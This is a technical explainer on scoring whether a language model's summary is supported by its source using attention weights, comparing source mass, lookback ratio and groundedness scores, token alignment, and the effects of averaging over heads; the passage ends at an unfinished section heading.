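# Attention on the source document as a measure of whether a generated summary is supported

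## What does attention on the source have to do with whether a summary is true to it?

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each earlier position in the text contributes to the calculation. Those positions hold the document, the user's instructions and the summary so far. Several research groups use the share of weight on the document as a sign that the document supports the summary. The method is appealing because it can flag doubtful passages using weights the model has to compute anyway, without a second model. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a record of these weights to pick out sentences in clinical summaries that a clinician should check.

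### Tokens, heads and weights

Take a short invented article:

> The council of Arden voted on Monday to build a footbridge. Work will start in May and cost two million euros.

And a summary of it:

> Arden will start work on a footbridge in May.

The article is the source. The summary has ten tokens if each word and the full stop counts as one token, though a real model might split "footbridge" in two. Besides the article, the prompt contains an instruction ("Summarise this article in one sentence") and, in chat models, markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they treat the prompt and the summary as one sequence in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

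The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every position and revises it at each layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads.

The design goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, the architecture behind these models. In each head, every position *i* has a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, and the current position has a query *q*. All three are vectors. The head compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

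aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. The exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes the weights sum to 1, so a head that puts more weight on one position must put less on the others.

Suppose the model has written "Arden will start work on a footbridge in" and has to choose the next token. One head might put 0.55 of its attention on the word "May" in the article, 0.15 on the rest of the article, 0.10 on the instruction and template, and 0.20 on the summary so far. Its source mass, the share of its attention on the source, is then 0.70. Another head in the same layer might put nearly all its attention on the word it has just processed. Each head has its own attention pattern, so getting one number for a token requires combining a thousand patterns.

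After the attention step, each layer applies a second network to every position separately. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information between positions, so the article can affect the summary only through attention heads. This is the best reason to think attention might reveal where a summary comes from.

### Faithful, factual, and how to score a detector

A summary is faithful if the source states or entails everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. If the Arden council later postpones the work to July, the summary above will still be faithful but no longer factual. If a summary correctly adds that Arden lies on a river, but the source doesn't state or entail this, the addition is factual but unfaithful.

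Unfaithful text comes in two main kinds. "Arden will start work on a footbridge in June" contradicts the source. "Arden will start work on a footbridge in May to ease traffic" adds a purpose that the source neither states nor rules out. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but they count any misuse of source material as intrinsic, not only contradiction. For example, one of their systems, given an article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan as a likely rival and doesn't indicate that he is a former mayor. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) uses "intrinsic" only for contradiction.

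Neither kind is rare. For Maynez and colleagues, three annotators judged summaries of 500 BBC articles by four systems of the time, and found something unfaithful in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries. They found the same in 77% of the reference summaries, which were the journalists' own opening sentences and often included details missing from the rest of the article. One such detail was the year of the London election, correctly given as 2016. Maynez and colleagues consider true additions like this acceptable, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they checked were wrong. Attention on the source could at best help measure faithfulness rather than factual accuracy, because true and false additions both come from outside the article, most likely from parametric knowledge, which is what the model stored in its weights during training.

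AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of the two measures researchers usually use to grade a detector of unfaithful text. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random unsupported item as more suspect than a random supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold chosen for flagging an item.

Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold. It is the mean of the detection rates on supported and unsupported items, so guessing gives 50%. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, prefer it to plain accuracy because 89.8% of the summaries in one of their test sets are faithful, so a detector that passed every summary would have a plain accuracy of 89.8%.

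Both figures depend on labels that are less reliable than the figures' precision suggests. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to judge summaries that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 49.6% were rated correct. Matys and colleagues used the same judge, summarization model and collection of articles, and got 74.4%. Both groups checked GPT-4o's judgments against people's on a small sample and found good agreement. The gap probably comes from differences in prompts and samples, but it is large enough to make scores from different papers hard to compare.

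### The hypothesis as an argument

The case for the score has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model writes supported tokens by reading the source, in the sense that the source's content shapes the choice of token.
2. Reading shows up as attention weight on the source.
3. Low attention on the source therefore signals unsupported text.

Published versions of the argument differ in emphasis. Matys and colleagues put it most bluntly, assuming that models give more factual answers when they pay more attention to the supplied text. Chuang and colleagues use the term contextual hallucination for cases where the model has the correct facts in its input and still gets them wrong, and they link it to the balance of attention between that input and the model's own output. They state the second premise conditionally, treating attention as useful to the extent that it measures how much weight the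 context gets. Yan and colleagues consider how concentrated the attention is as well as how much there is. They expect tokens in a faithful sentence to attend strongly to particular passages and tokens in a hallucinated one to spread their attention thinly, and they score each token by the weight on its most-attended source sentence.

If every supported token comes with attention on the source, then a token without such attention is unsupported, but a token with plenty of it may be unsupported too. A model could write "June" while many heads put most of their weight on the article's "May". To catch most errors, the score needs a further assumption, that unsupported tokens usually come with little attention on the source. This is easier to believe of an addition such as "to ease traffic" than of a wrong month. Some tokens may also get little attention on the source without being errors. The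 "a" before "footbridge" depends as much on English grammar as on the article, so low attention there would not suggest a mistake. Later sections test each premise.

### From cross-attention to a share

The idea is older than decoder-only summarisers, but in earlier models the share of attention on the source carried no information about support, so researchers had to look for other signs. Those models had an encoder that turned the source into vectors and a decoder that wrote the output. In the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, the decoder uses self-attention over its own output so far and, separately, cross-attention over the encoder's vectors. Cross-attention covers only the source, so its weights on the source sum to 1 at every step. A cross-attention head therefore puts all its weight on the Arden article whether the decoder is writing "May", "June" or "to ease traffic".

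One candidate was an explicit switch. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built the pointer-generator, a summariser that at each step mixes writing a word from its vocabulary with copying one from the source:

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (total attention on the occurrences of w in the source)

The model computes p_gen, a number between 0 and 1, for every token. On news articles it averaged 0.17 at test time, so the model mostly copied. A high p_gen is a poor sign that the model has departed from the source, because p_gen depends in large part on grammar. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a token's part of speech alone accounted for 59% of the variation in p_gen. Punctuation at the end of a sentence averaged 0.915, against 0.204 for all tokens, though a full stop cannot add an unsupported claim. Copying does have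 some connection to support, since factual errors appeared when they forced the model to copy less. But copying does not reduce misrepresentation of the source. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the pointer-generator had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination of the four systems, 63.3%, but its rate of intrinsic hallucination, 19.9%, was no better than the others'.

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured how much the source and the words already written each contribute to a translation model's predictions. They noted that researchers usually blamed hallucination on too strong an influence from the words already written, but that no existing method compared that influence with the source's. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network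 and divides it among the input tokens so that the contributions sum to 1. When they gave the decoder a random, unrelated opening, even one token long, the source's contribution dropped sharply.

That apparent support for the hypothesis did not extend to hallucinations that a model had produced by itself, which Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They misspelled words, changed capitals or inserted a stray token in English sentences, and collected 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation became detached from the original. The source's contribution was slightly higher in these cases than in the good translations, by about 0.1. The hallucinations differed more clearly in how that contribution was distributed. A few source tokens supplied most of it, and the distribution hardly changed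 from one step to the next. These were small translation models, and contribution was measured as relevance, which is not the same quantity as attention weight, so the result is not conclusive for summaries, but it does count against the assumption that models produce unsupported text without drawing on the source.

*Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products* (Marfurt and Henderson, 2022) also uses the attention pattern, in this case for summarisation. Marfurt and Henderson noticed that when BART, an encoder-decoder summariser, copies a passage, its cross-attention forms a diagonal, with consecutive summary tokens attending to the matching consecutive source tokens. Their method aligns a summary token with the source if the same token is among the four source positions with the most weight, then settles the gaps by a vote among neighbouring tokens.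 The hallucination score combines the fraction of a sentence left unaligned with the model's uncertainty about each next word. Its AUROC was 0.89 on an existing dataset and 0.73 on a harder one that they annotated themselves. A baseline that only matched words between summary and article reached 0.88 and 0.68, so much of the information in the attention pattern was also available from the text. Neither their method nor any rival detected intrinsic hallucinations well. Later detectors, including that of Onyshchuk and colleagues, use distances from optimal transport theory to measure how concentrated cross-attention is.

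The share of attention on the source became informative when models dropped the encoder. Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, joined source and summary into one sequence, with a separator token between them, and trained a decoder alone to predict each next token. They did this partly to handle longer inputs, since the encoder-decoder version failed to learn from inputs of 2,000 tokens and the decoder alone coped with 4,000. As a side effect, source and summary now shared one attention distribution, so the source mass of 0.70 in the Arden example could be 0.30 at the next token. Matys and colleagues see an advantage in the weights on the source no longer summing to 1, because the total can then differ between examples. The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues, which compares attention on the context with attention on the generated text,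 also depends on the two sharing a distribution. But the instructions, the template and the growing summary are part of that distribution too, and any of them can take weight from the source for reasons unrelated to whether the next token is supported.

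## How is the score computed for a single token?

Once source and summary share one attention distribution, there are several ways to turn the weights on the source into a score, and they can give very different numbers for the same attention pattern. All of them start from a row of weights, the ones a head gives to every position processed so far. The row has three parts: the source (S), the summary so far (G) and the rest of the prompt (T), which holds the instructions, the template and usually the first token of the whole sequence. If m(S) stands for the sum of the weights on the source, and m(G) and m(T) for the sums on the other two parts, then

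m(S) + m(G) + m(T) = 1

### Four scores

The simplest score is the source mass, m(S). Matys and colleagues call it AggTruth Sum and compute it for every head and every generated token. Some of their other measures need weights that sum to 1, so for those they add the attention outside the source as one extra entry instead of rescaling the source weights.

A variant leaves out the rest of the prompt and divides by what remains:

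renormalised mass = m(S) / (m(S) + m(G))

Dividing a head's attention on the source by its attention on the source and summary combined keeps the head from scoring low merely because it puts most of its weight on the template. But the score doesn't show how large that combined attention is. A head with 0.02 on the source and 0.01 on the summary scores 0.67, the same as a head with 0.60 and 0.30.

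The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues looks similar but uses means instead of sums. If the source has N tokens and the summary so far has n, and only the source counts as context, then

lookback ratio = (m(S)/N) / (m(S)/N + m(G)/n)

Suppose a head puts a total weight of 0.6 on a source of 1,000 tokens, 0.3 on the 100 summary tokens written so far, and 0.1 on the template and first token. The three scores are:

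| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source mass | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Renormalised mass | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) | 0.67 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0030) | 0.17 |

The lookback ratio compares the attention on the average source token with that on the average summary token, and a value of 0.5 means that the two get equal weight. Papers often describe it as a fraction of attention, which is incorrect. In the example, the average summary token gets five times the weight of the average source token, so the ratio is 1/6, or 0.17, even though the source as a whole gets twice as much attention as the summary, a share of 0.67. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) give the correct formula in *LEMON*, a detector designed to work on models it was not trained on, but then write that a low ratio means "the model attended mostly to the response so far", which is false in the example.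 The difference between 0.67 and 0.17 comes entirely from the two lengths, N and n, so the ratio can change as the summary grows even if the attention masses stay the same.

This matters less for a trained detector. Chuang and colleagues feed the ratios of all heads into a logistic regression, which can learn that 0.17 is high for one head and low for another. It matters more if someone sets a threshold on the raw ratio or reads it as the percentage of attention on the source. The right way to compute that percentage is to sum the attention weights. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which analyses models that make decisions from images and text, sums the weights on the image, the text prompt and the output so far, then averages each sum over all heads. The three resulting numbers add up to 1.

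The formula called the "lookback ratio" also varies between papers. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses the name for a set of numbers, one for each segment of the text, normalised across the segments. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio rises when the model attends more to its own response, which is the opposite of the original direction. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) distinguish the mass on the prompt, which is a sum, from the lookback ratio, which they derive from that sum by dividing by the number of tokens.

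The fourth score measures how concentrated the attention is. ClinTrace, the system that Yan and colleagues built for clinical summaries, first averages the weights over all heads and layers, giving one averaged weight āᵢ for each position. It then adds up these weights within each sentence of the source and takes the largest total:

groundedness = max over source sentences k of Σ āᵢ, summed over the positions i in sentence k

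Suppose the averaged mass on the whole source is 0.60, and the source has 40 sentences of 25 tokens each. If the model spreads its attention evenly over the source, each sentence gets 0.015, so groundedness is 0.015. If one sentence gets 0.30 and the others share the rest, groundedness is 0.30, although the source mass is still 0.60. Groundedness can't exceed the source mass or fall below the source mass divided by the number of sentences.

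Real values are closer to the low end. In the clinical summaries of Yan and colleagues, sentences written by the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B averaged 0.021 when ClinTrace traced them to the right source sentences and 0.006 when it traced them to the wrong ones. For the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, the averages were 0.023 and 0.020. Even the most-attended source sentence typically gets only about 2% of the averaged attention, so a threshold has to separate very small numbers.

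### Which tokens count as context

Papers often don't say whether the "context" includes the instructions, the template and the first token. According to Matys and colleagues, Lookback Lens counts the entire prompt, including the system prompt and the user's question, while their own method counts only the passage. They expect counting the whole prompt to be less robust to prompt changes. Volodichev and colleagues also treat everything before the response as the prompt. ClinTrace uses only source tokens, and treats an image in the source as a unit alongside the sentences.

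In the example above, counting the whole prompt as context instead of only the source makes little difference to the lookback ratio. If the template and first token take up 50 positions, the context becomes 1,050 tokens with a total weight of 0.7, and the ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.18. The mass changes more, from 0.60 to 0.70. The choice can matter much more for the ratio in heads that put most of their weight on the first token, for reasons that have little to do with its content. Suppose a head puts 0.8 there, 0.1 on the source and 0.1 on the summary. Its lookback ratio is 0.09 if only the source counts as context and 0.46 if the whole prompt does.

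For summarisation, counting only attention on the source is easier to justify, because an instruction such as "Summarise this article in one sentence" contains no facts that could support a claim. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that take speech as input. It adapts the lookback ratio to count only the audio tokens as input, because the text prompt contains only instructions. Counting only the source is harder to justify for question answering, because a question can supply a name or date that the answer repeats.

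Counting only attention on the source requires knowing exactly where the source starts and ends in the token sequence. Whoever builds the prompt can easily record these positions, but the whole-prompt version doesn't need them.

### Which step belongs to which token

A token could be scored by the row of attention weights used to choose it or by the row computed from the token itself. Suppose the model has written "Arden will start work on a footbridge in". It computes the first row with the query from "in", the newest token, and uses the result to pick "May". It then computes the second row with the query from "May" to choose the token that follows.

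Chuang and colleagues use the producing step, in which the query at the preceding position produces the token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues say so explicitly when they describe the lookback ratio. The model computes the attention weights before it picks a token, so the weights are the same for every candidate. If the model picked "June" instead of "May", the four scores would not change. No way of combining heads would let a classifier distinguish the two, because every weight in every layer would be the same too.

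A score from the step that produces a token depends on the context in which the model chose the token, not on which token it chose. If two summaries sampled from the same prompt are identical until one continues with "May" and the other with "June", those two words get the same score. The score might still be useful if models tend to make mistakes where they put little weight on the source, because tokens with low scores would then be wrong more often on average.

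Chuang and colleagues note that the shared pattern affects their method for steering a model away from errors. Their detector cannot choose between single tokens, so they have the model write several candidate continuations, eight in their main experiments, each eight tokens long. They average the lookback ratios over each continuation, keep the one the detector rates most likely to be factual, and repeat until the text ends. The candidates' attention can differ only from the second token on, because the same attention row produces the first token of every candidate.

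Matys and colleagues argue for the other row, the one from the step that generates token t + 1, because token t can influence the attention weights only after the model has generated it. Otherwise, they write, each token gets the features of its predecessor. With their alignment, "May" and "June" can get different scores. They present it as a hypothesis and don't report a test that compares the two alignments. The token's own row also has a weakness, because the model uses it to predict the next token. After "June", a head might attend to the source for the cost of the work, and the resulting high source mass would be weak evidence about whether "June" was right.

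Volodichev and colleagues use the token's own row too. In their setting, a model reads a finished answer instead of writing it, so every token in the answer already has a row.

The two alignments differ by a single position, so the choice between them matters most when scoring individual tokens. A detector that averages over eight tokens uses seven of the same eight rows under either alignment.

At the step that produces the first summary token, the summary is still empty, so the mean attention weight per summary token is zero divided by zero. Bar-Shalom and colleagues set this mean to 0, and the formula in *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) has the same effect. The first token therefore gets a lookback ratio of 1 regardless of the attention weights. A detector that scores single tokens or very short answers should leave this value out.

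### From tokens to sentences

A reader wants to know which sentence or phrase to check, so a detector has to combine token scores. Chuang and colleagues average each head's lookback ratio over a span and give the averages to the classifier. They define spans in two ways. The first uses annotated spans, each entirely supported or entirely unsupported. These make clean training data, but such annotations don't exist for a summary the model is still writing. The second slides an eight-token window over the text and counts a window as hallucinated if it overlaps an unsupported span at all. Matys and colleagues use the same window length and move forward one token at a time.

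Using windows makes an error harder to locate. The sentence "Arden will start work on a footbridge in June." has ten tokens, counting the full stop, so it has three windows of eight. Two of them contain the error, "June", and count as hallucinated, although the other seven tokens in each are fine. The detector therefore has to find the signal from one token in an average over eight.

Averaging over a whole sentence weakens the signal further. Suppose "June" has a source mass of 0.2 and the other nine tokens have 0.7 each. The mean is 0.65, against 0.70 for a sentence without the error, and normal variation between sentences could easily hide that difference. The maximum is 0.7 either way. The minimum of 0.2 picks out the error, but a grammatical word like "a" or "on" could produce the same minimum in a correct sentence.

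Yan and colleagues compared several rules for combining groundedness scores, and the best one depended on the model. They measured how well each rule separated supported from unsupported sentences, by AUROC:

| Rule | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.518 |
| Maximum | 0.727 | 0.586 |
| Median | 0.763 | 0.476 |
| Minimum | 0.752 | 0.451 |

All four rules work about equally well for HuatuoGPT, the medical model, but only the maximum is clearly better than guessing for Qwen3-8B. The paper's main comparison uses the rule that did best for each model in these same results, the mean for HuatuoGPT and the maximum for Qwen3, so the figure of 0.586 is probably somewhat optimistic. Someone who had chosen the mean in advance would have concluded that groundedness does not work for Qwen3.

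They also tried the standard deviation of the token scores within a sentence. Its AUROC was only 0.275 for HuatuoGPT, which they count among the poor results. But an AUROC that far below 0.5 is informative, because reversing the direction of the score would raise it to 0.725.

Other detectors summarize the token scores with more than one statistic. Volodichev and colleagues compute the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of several attention measures over the answer, then use a selection procedure to choose which to keep.

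The following pseudocode computes all four scores for each token and then averages over windows:

```
S = source positions
for each summary token t:
    q = position of t        # for the producing step: position of t, minus 1
    G = summary positions up to and including q
    for each layer l and head h:
        a = row of weights for layer l, head h, query position q
        s = sum of a[i] for i in S
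        g = sum of a[i] for i in G
        mass[t, l, h]     = s
        renorm[t, l, h]   = s / (s + g)
        lookback[t, l, h] = (s/|S|) / (s/|S| + g/|G|)   # if G is empty, use 0 for g/|G|
    avg = mean of the rows over all l and h
    grounded[t] = largest sum of avg[i] over any one source sentence

for each window of 8 consecutive summary tokens:
    average each score over the window, separately for each head
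```

The code produces three numbers per head and one for the whole model. Matys et al. and Chuang et al. pass the separate head scores to a trained classifier, whereas ClinTrace averages the heads at the start, so it needs no training.

### Getting hold of the weights

The calculation is only addition and division, but the software that runs language models often doesn't return the attention weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for the widely used Transformers software library, explains why. Basic attention stores the full matrix of weights in memory, which slows the model down, so optimised versions rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic.

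FlashAttention, the best known of these, works through the earlier positions in blocks and never holds a complete row of weights. For each row, it tracks the largest query-key score so far, the running sum of the exponentials, and the running weighted sum of the value vectors. When a block contains a new largest score, it rescales both sums. After the last block, it divides the weighted sum by the sum of the exponentials to get the head's exact output.

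This saves considerable memory. Volodichev and colleagues estimate that the full matrix for one layer of 32 heads takes about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000. Keeping the matrices for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would take 152 GiB for a text of 8,400 tokens, more than their GPU holds.

Most of this is rows for prompt positions, which none of the four scores use. Scoring a 100-token summary of a 1,000-token article requires only 100 rows per head, or about a quarter of a gigabyte for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B at two bytes per weight. A program that sums each row as soon as it is available needs to store only the sums.

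Yan and colleagues say ClinTrace adds nothing to inference beyond turning on attention output, but this usually means switching to a slower attention implementation. The slowdown depends on the workload. *VisConf* (2026) replayed stored answers from a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and compared attention that returns its weights with FlashAttention-2. The median running time was 0.99 times that of FlashAttention-2 with 8 answers per prompt, 1.01 times with 16 and 1.18 times with 32. For Llama-2-13B, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that extracting the weights and running their detector added 6% to 8% to the time per token, though they timed this on a single example. In the faster of their two versions, the detector took 0.3 of the 2.6 added milliseconds, and extracting the attention and updating the detector's data structure took the rest.

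One can also generate the summary with fast attention and collect the scores in a second pass over the prompt and the finished summary. For the same model and text, this gives the same attention weights as generation, apart from rounding. The second pass is faster than generation because every token is already known, so the model can process all the summary positions in parallel. If the system has kept the prompt's keys and values from the first pass, it has to recompute only the summary's rows.

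Volodichev and colleagues show that this second pass can also use fast attention. Source mass is a ratio of two sums of exponentials, and FlashAttention already keeps a running total for the denominator. They add a second running total that includes only the prompt positions, rescale it in the same way, and divide it by the first at the end. The same method would work with the source positions alone. ClinTrace would need a running total for each source sentence.

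They collected the statistics for five published detectors at once, in every head of Qwen3-8B, which added 16% to the time of a forward pass over 2,000 tokens and 1.4% over 35,000 tokens. On a text of 7,200 tokens with a 785-token response, their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB of memory, while computing the full weights one layer at a time added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB. The method is of little use on very short texts, where fixed overheads dominate. With inputs of 90 to 253 tokens, a forward pass took 108 milliseconds instead of 33. The method also works only on a complete response, so it cannot yet flag an error while the model is writing.

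The score can't be computed directly for closed models, because their providers don't give users the attention weights. The usual workaround is to run an open model, called a proxy, on the source and the finished summary, and to use its attention weights instead. Volodichev and colleagues do this for question answering, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. However, the argument for the score was that a model writes supported tokens by reading the source, and the proxy did not write the tokens. Its weights show at most whether a reader connects the summary to something in the source. For this reason, Chuang and colleagues avoided text that the model had not written itself in their main experiments, arguing that attention weights mean more when the same model has written the text. A proxy may still detect errors well, since a detector doesn't have to explain how an error arose.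 Volodichev and colleagues considered the lookback ratio as one of their attention measures, but their selection procedure, which they ran on a single question-answering dataset, did not keep it in any form.

Some open models do not produce a full row of attention weights over the source in every layer. In a layer with sliding-window attention, each position attends only to a fixed number of the most recent positions. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a source of 10,000, such a layer has no weights for more than half of the source. Its source mass covers only the end of the document and shrinks as the summary grows and pushes the source out of the window. Matys and colleagues limited their texts to 4,096 tokens because some of the models they tested work this way, and they cite Google's Gemma 2. Volodichev and colleagues' software skips sliding-window layers entirely. If a model also has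 layers that attend to everything, a score can use those alone, but it then describes only part of the model.

Linear-attention and other recurrent layers compress everything before the current position into a fixed-size state. They have no softmax weights over individual positions, so none of the four scores exists for them. Falcon-H1 runs recurrent components alongside ordinary attention heads, so the scores can be computed only for the heads. The Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models in the experiments above have ordinary attention in every layer. For other open-weight models, the configuration file published with the weights normally lists the type of each layer and the length of any window.

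## What is lost when the score is averaged over all heads?

Yan and colleagues argue that averaging attention over all layers and heads, as ClinTrace does, removes noise. They write that individual heads may follow syntax, position or meaning, but that their mean is a stable estimate of how relevant each part of the source is and carries over to other model architectures. They cite earlier work for this claim. Their own experiments compare ways of combining tokens but don't compare ways of combining heads.

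The average also needs no labelled examples, so it can't overfit them, unlike a classifier that learns a weight for each head. When Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens on summaries and tested it on question answering, its AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

ClinTrace's source citations show that some useful information survives averaging. ClinTrace assigns each summary token to the source sentence with the most averaged attention, then cites the sentences that receive a large enough share of the tokens. On radiology reports, these citations reached an F1 score (which penalises both missing and superfluous citations) of 92% for Qwen3-8B and 97% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, against 27% and 28% for random citations. The reference citations came from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the same averaged weights barely separated Qwen3-8B's supported sentences from its unsupported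 ones.

Attention averaged over all heads can work well for citing a source sentence but badly for detecting unsupported text. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,024 heads copy words from the source, and each puts 0.9 of its attention on the sentence that contains "May". Together they add 20 × 0.9 / 1,024, or about 0.018, to that sentence's averaged weight. If the other heads contribute an averaged mass of 0.60, spread evenly over 40 source sentences, each sentence gets 0.015 from them. The right sentence then has 0.033, more than twice as much as any other. Because a citation depends only on this ranking within one token's attention, 20 heads can determine it. They have much less effect on detecting unsupported text, which requires comparing the totals of different tokens.

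### How a change in a few heads disappears

Suppose the source mass of the 20 copying heads drops from 0.9 to 0.1 when the model starts to write something unsupported. The average over all heads falls by 20 × 0.8 / 1,024, or about 0.016. If the source mass of 32 other heads rises by 0.5 at the same time, the average doesn't change, because 32 × 0.5 equals 20 × 0.8.

Even without such cancellation, a drop of 0.016 is useful only if the average doesn't vary much for other reasons. If each of n heads has a source mass with standard deviation σ, and any two heads have a correlation of ρ, then

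variance of the average = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If σ = 0.2, n = 1,024 and the heads vary independently (ρ = 0), the average has a standard deviation of about 0.006. The drop of 0.016 is then 2.5 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores follow a normal distribution. In this case averaging removes noise, as Yan and colleagues suggest.

If the correlation between heads is only 0.05, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.045. Adding more heads would hardly reduce it, because averaging removes only the noise that heads do not share. The same drop is now a third of a standard deviation, for an AUROC of about 0.60. Averaging also dilutes the signal whenever few heads carry it. A mean of the 20 copying heads alone would fall by 0.8, or nearly 13 of its own standard deviations.

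Real heads are far from independent. Matys and colleagues found them so strongly correlated that choosing heads by their correlations with one another didn't work. We can't estimate ρ from this finding, because some of the correlation may come from support itself, which could affect many heads at once. But other factors probably also make heads vary together, such as whether the next token is a name or a full stop.

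### Heads with positive and negative weights

A plain average gives every head the same weight. The weights that Lookback Lens learns for the 1,024 heads of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model differ in size and sign. A higher lookback ratio raises the detector's predicted probability that the text is supported if the head's weight is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative.

To see how the information is distributed, Chuang and colleagues picked heads by their weights in the full detector and trained new detectors on those heads alone. The table gives the AUROC of detectors trained on question answering and tested on summaries, using annotated spans:

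| Heads kept | 10 heads | 50 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights of either sign | 0.712 | 0.823 | 0.828 |
| Most positive weights | 0.651 | 0.749 | 0.754 |
| Most negative weights | 0.595 | 0.675 | 0.744 |

Using all 1,024 heads gives a score of 0.853, and the 100 heads with the largest weights do nearly as well. Using only heads with positive weights, or only heads with negative weights, does clearly worse, and at 100 heads the positive ones are barely ahead of the negative ones. Detectors trained on summaries and tested on question answering show the same pattern, scoring 0.820 with all heads, 0.811 with the 100 largest weights, 0.744 with the most positive and 0.730 with the most negative.

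Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads ground the text in the context, while the negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written. In the Arden example, the summary might continue "It will cost two million euros." A head that links "It" to the footbridge should attend to the summary, so it might be a bad sign if its attention shifts to the article. Chuang and colleagues show an answer in which the model invented the phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". During that phrase, the ten most positive heads had lower lookback ratios and the ten most negative had slightly higher ones. This is only one example, and they leave further investigation to future work.

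If the conjecture is right, an average over all heads counts the negative heads in the wrong direction. The experiment doesn't measure how much this harms detection, because it has no comparison detector that weights all heads equally.

Some layers are also more informative than others. Chuang and colleagues trained detectors on four layers at a time, which is 128 heads. For detectors trained on question answering and tested on summaries, layers 13 to 16 and 17 to 20 were best, with AUROCs of 0.812 and 0.808. The first four layers reached 0.696, and none of the three groups in the last 12 layers exceeded 0.664. For detectors trained on summaries and tested on question answering, the same two middle groups were again best, both at 0.782, but the late layers did better than the early ones. No group did as well as all the layers together. A plain average gives the last 12 layers 1.5 times the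 weight of the middle eight because there are more of them.

### What a negative weight means

Results for individual heads seem to contradict the division into positive and negative heads. Matys and colleagues used Welch's t-test to compare each head's mean attention mass on the source for supported and unsupported text. For most combinations of model and dataset, most heads put significantly more mass on the source when the text was supported, and in some datasets almost all heads did. If nearly all heads shift in the same direction, averaging them should cancel little of the difference.

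The two studies used different measures, source mass and the lookback ratio. But their results could disagree even if the measures were identical, because a regression weight reflects what a head adds beyond the other heads, not how it behaves by itself.

Imagine two heads whose source mass rises and falls together by up to 0.2, depending on the kind of word the model is about to write. Apart from this shared fluctuation, they have the following values:

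| | Supported text | Unsupported text |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Head B | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| A minus B | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average of A and B | 0.525 | 0.45 |

Heads A and B both attend more to the source when the text is supported, but they also share a fluctuation. Subtracting B from A removes the fluctuation and always leaves 0.15 for supported text and 0.10 for unsupported text, which separates the two perfectly. A classifier would therefore give B a negative weight, even though B passes the t-test in the expected direction. Averaging the heads keeps the whole fluctuation, which can easily hide the 0.075 difference between the average scores for supported and unsupported text. Averaging can therefore lose the signal even when every head attends more to the source for supported text.

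The negative weights in Lookback Lens are therefore weak evidence for heads that specialise in consistency. Some of these heads may only correct for fluctuations in others. The detector trained on the 100 most negative heads doesn't show that they specialise in consistency either, because a newly trained classifier can give those heads weights of either sign. A better test would check the direction of each negative head separately, using the same data and ratio.

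Matys and colleagues ran their t-tests partly to find out why keeping only heads with positive weights worked so well in some of their experiments, but the reason remains unclear. They label unsupported text as 1 and supported text as 0, so a positive weight should mean that the classifier treats a head's attention to the source as a sign of hallucination. That makes the success of these heads harder to explain, unless the classifier used the opposite labels.

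### Keeping some of the heads

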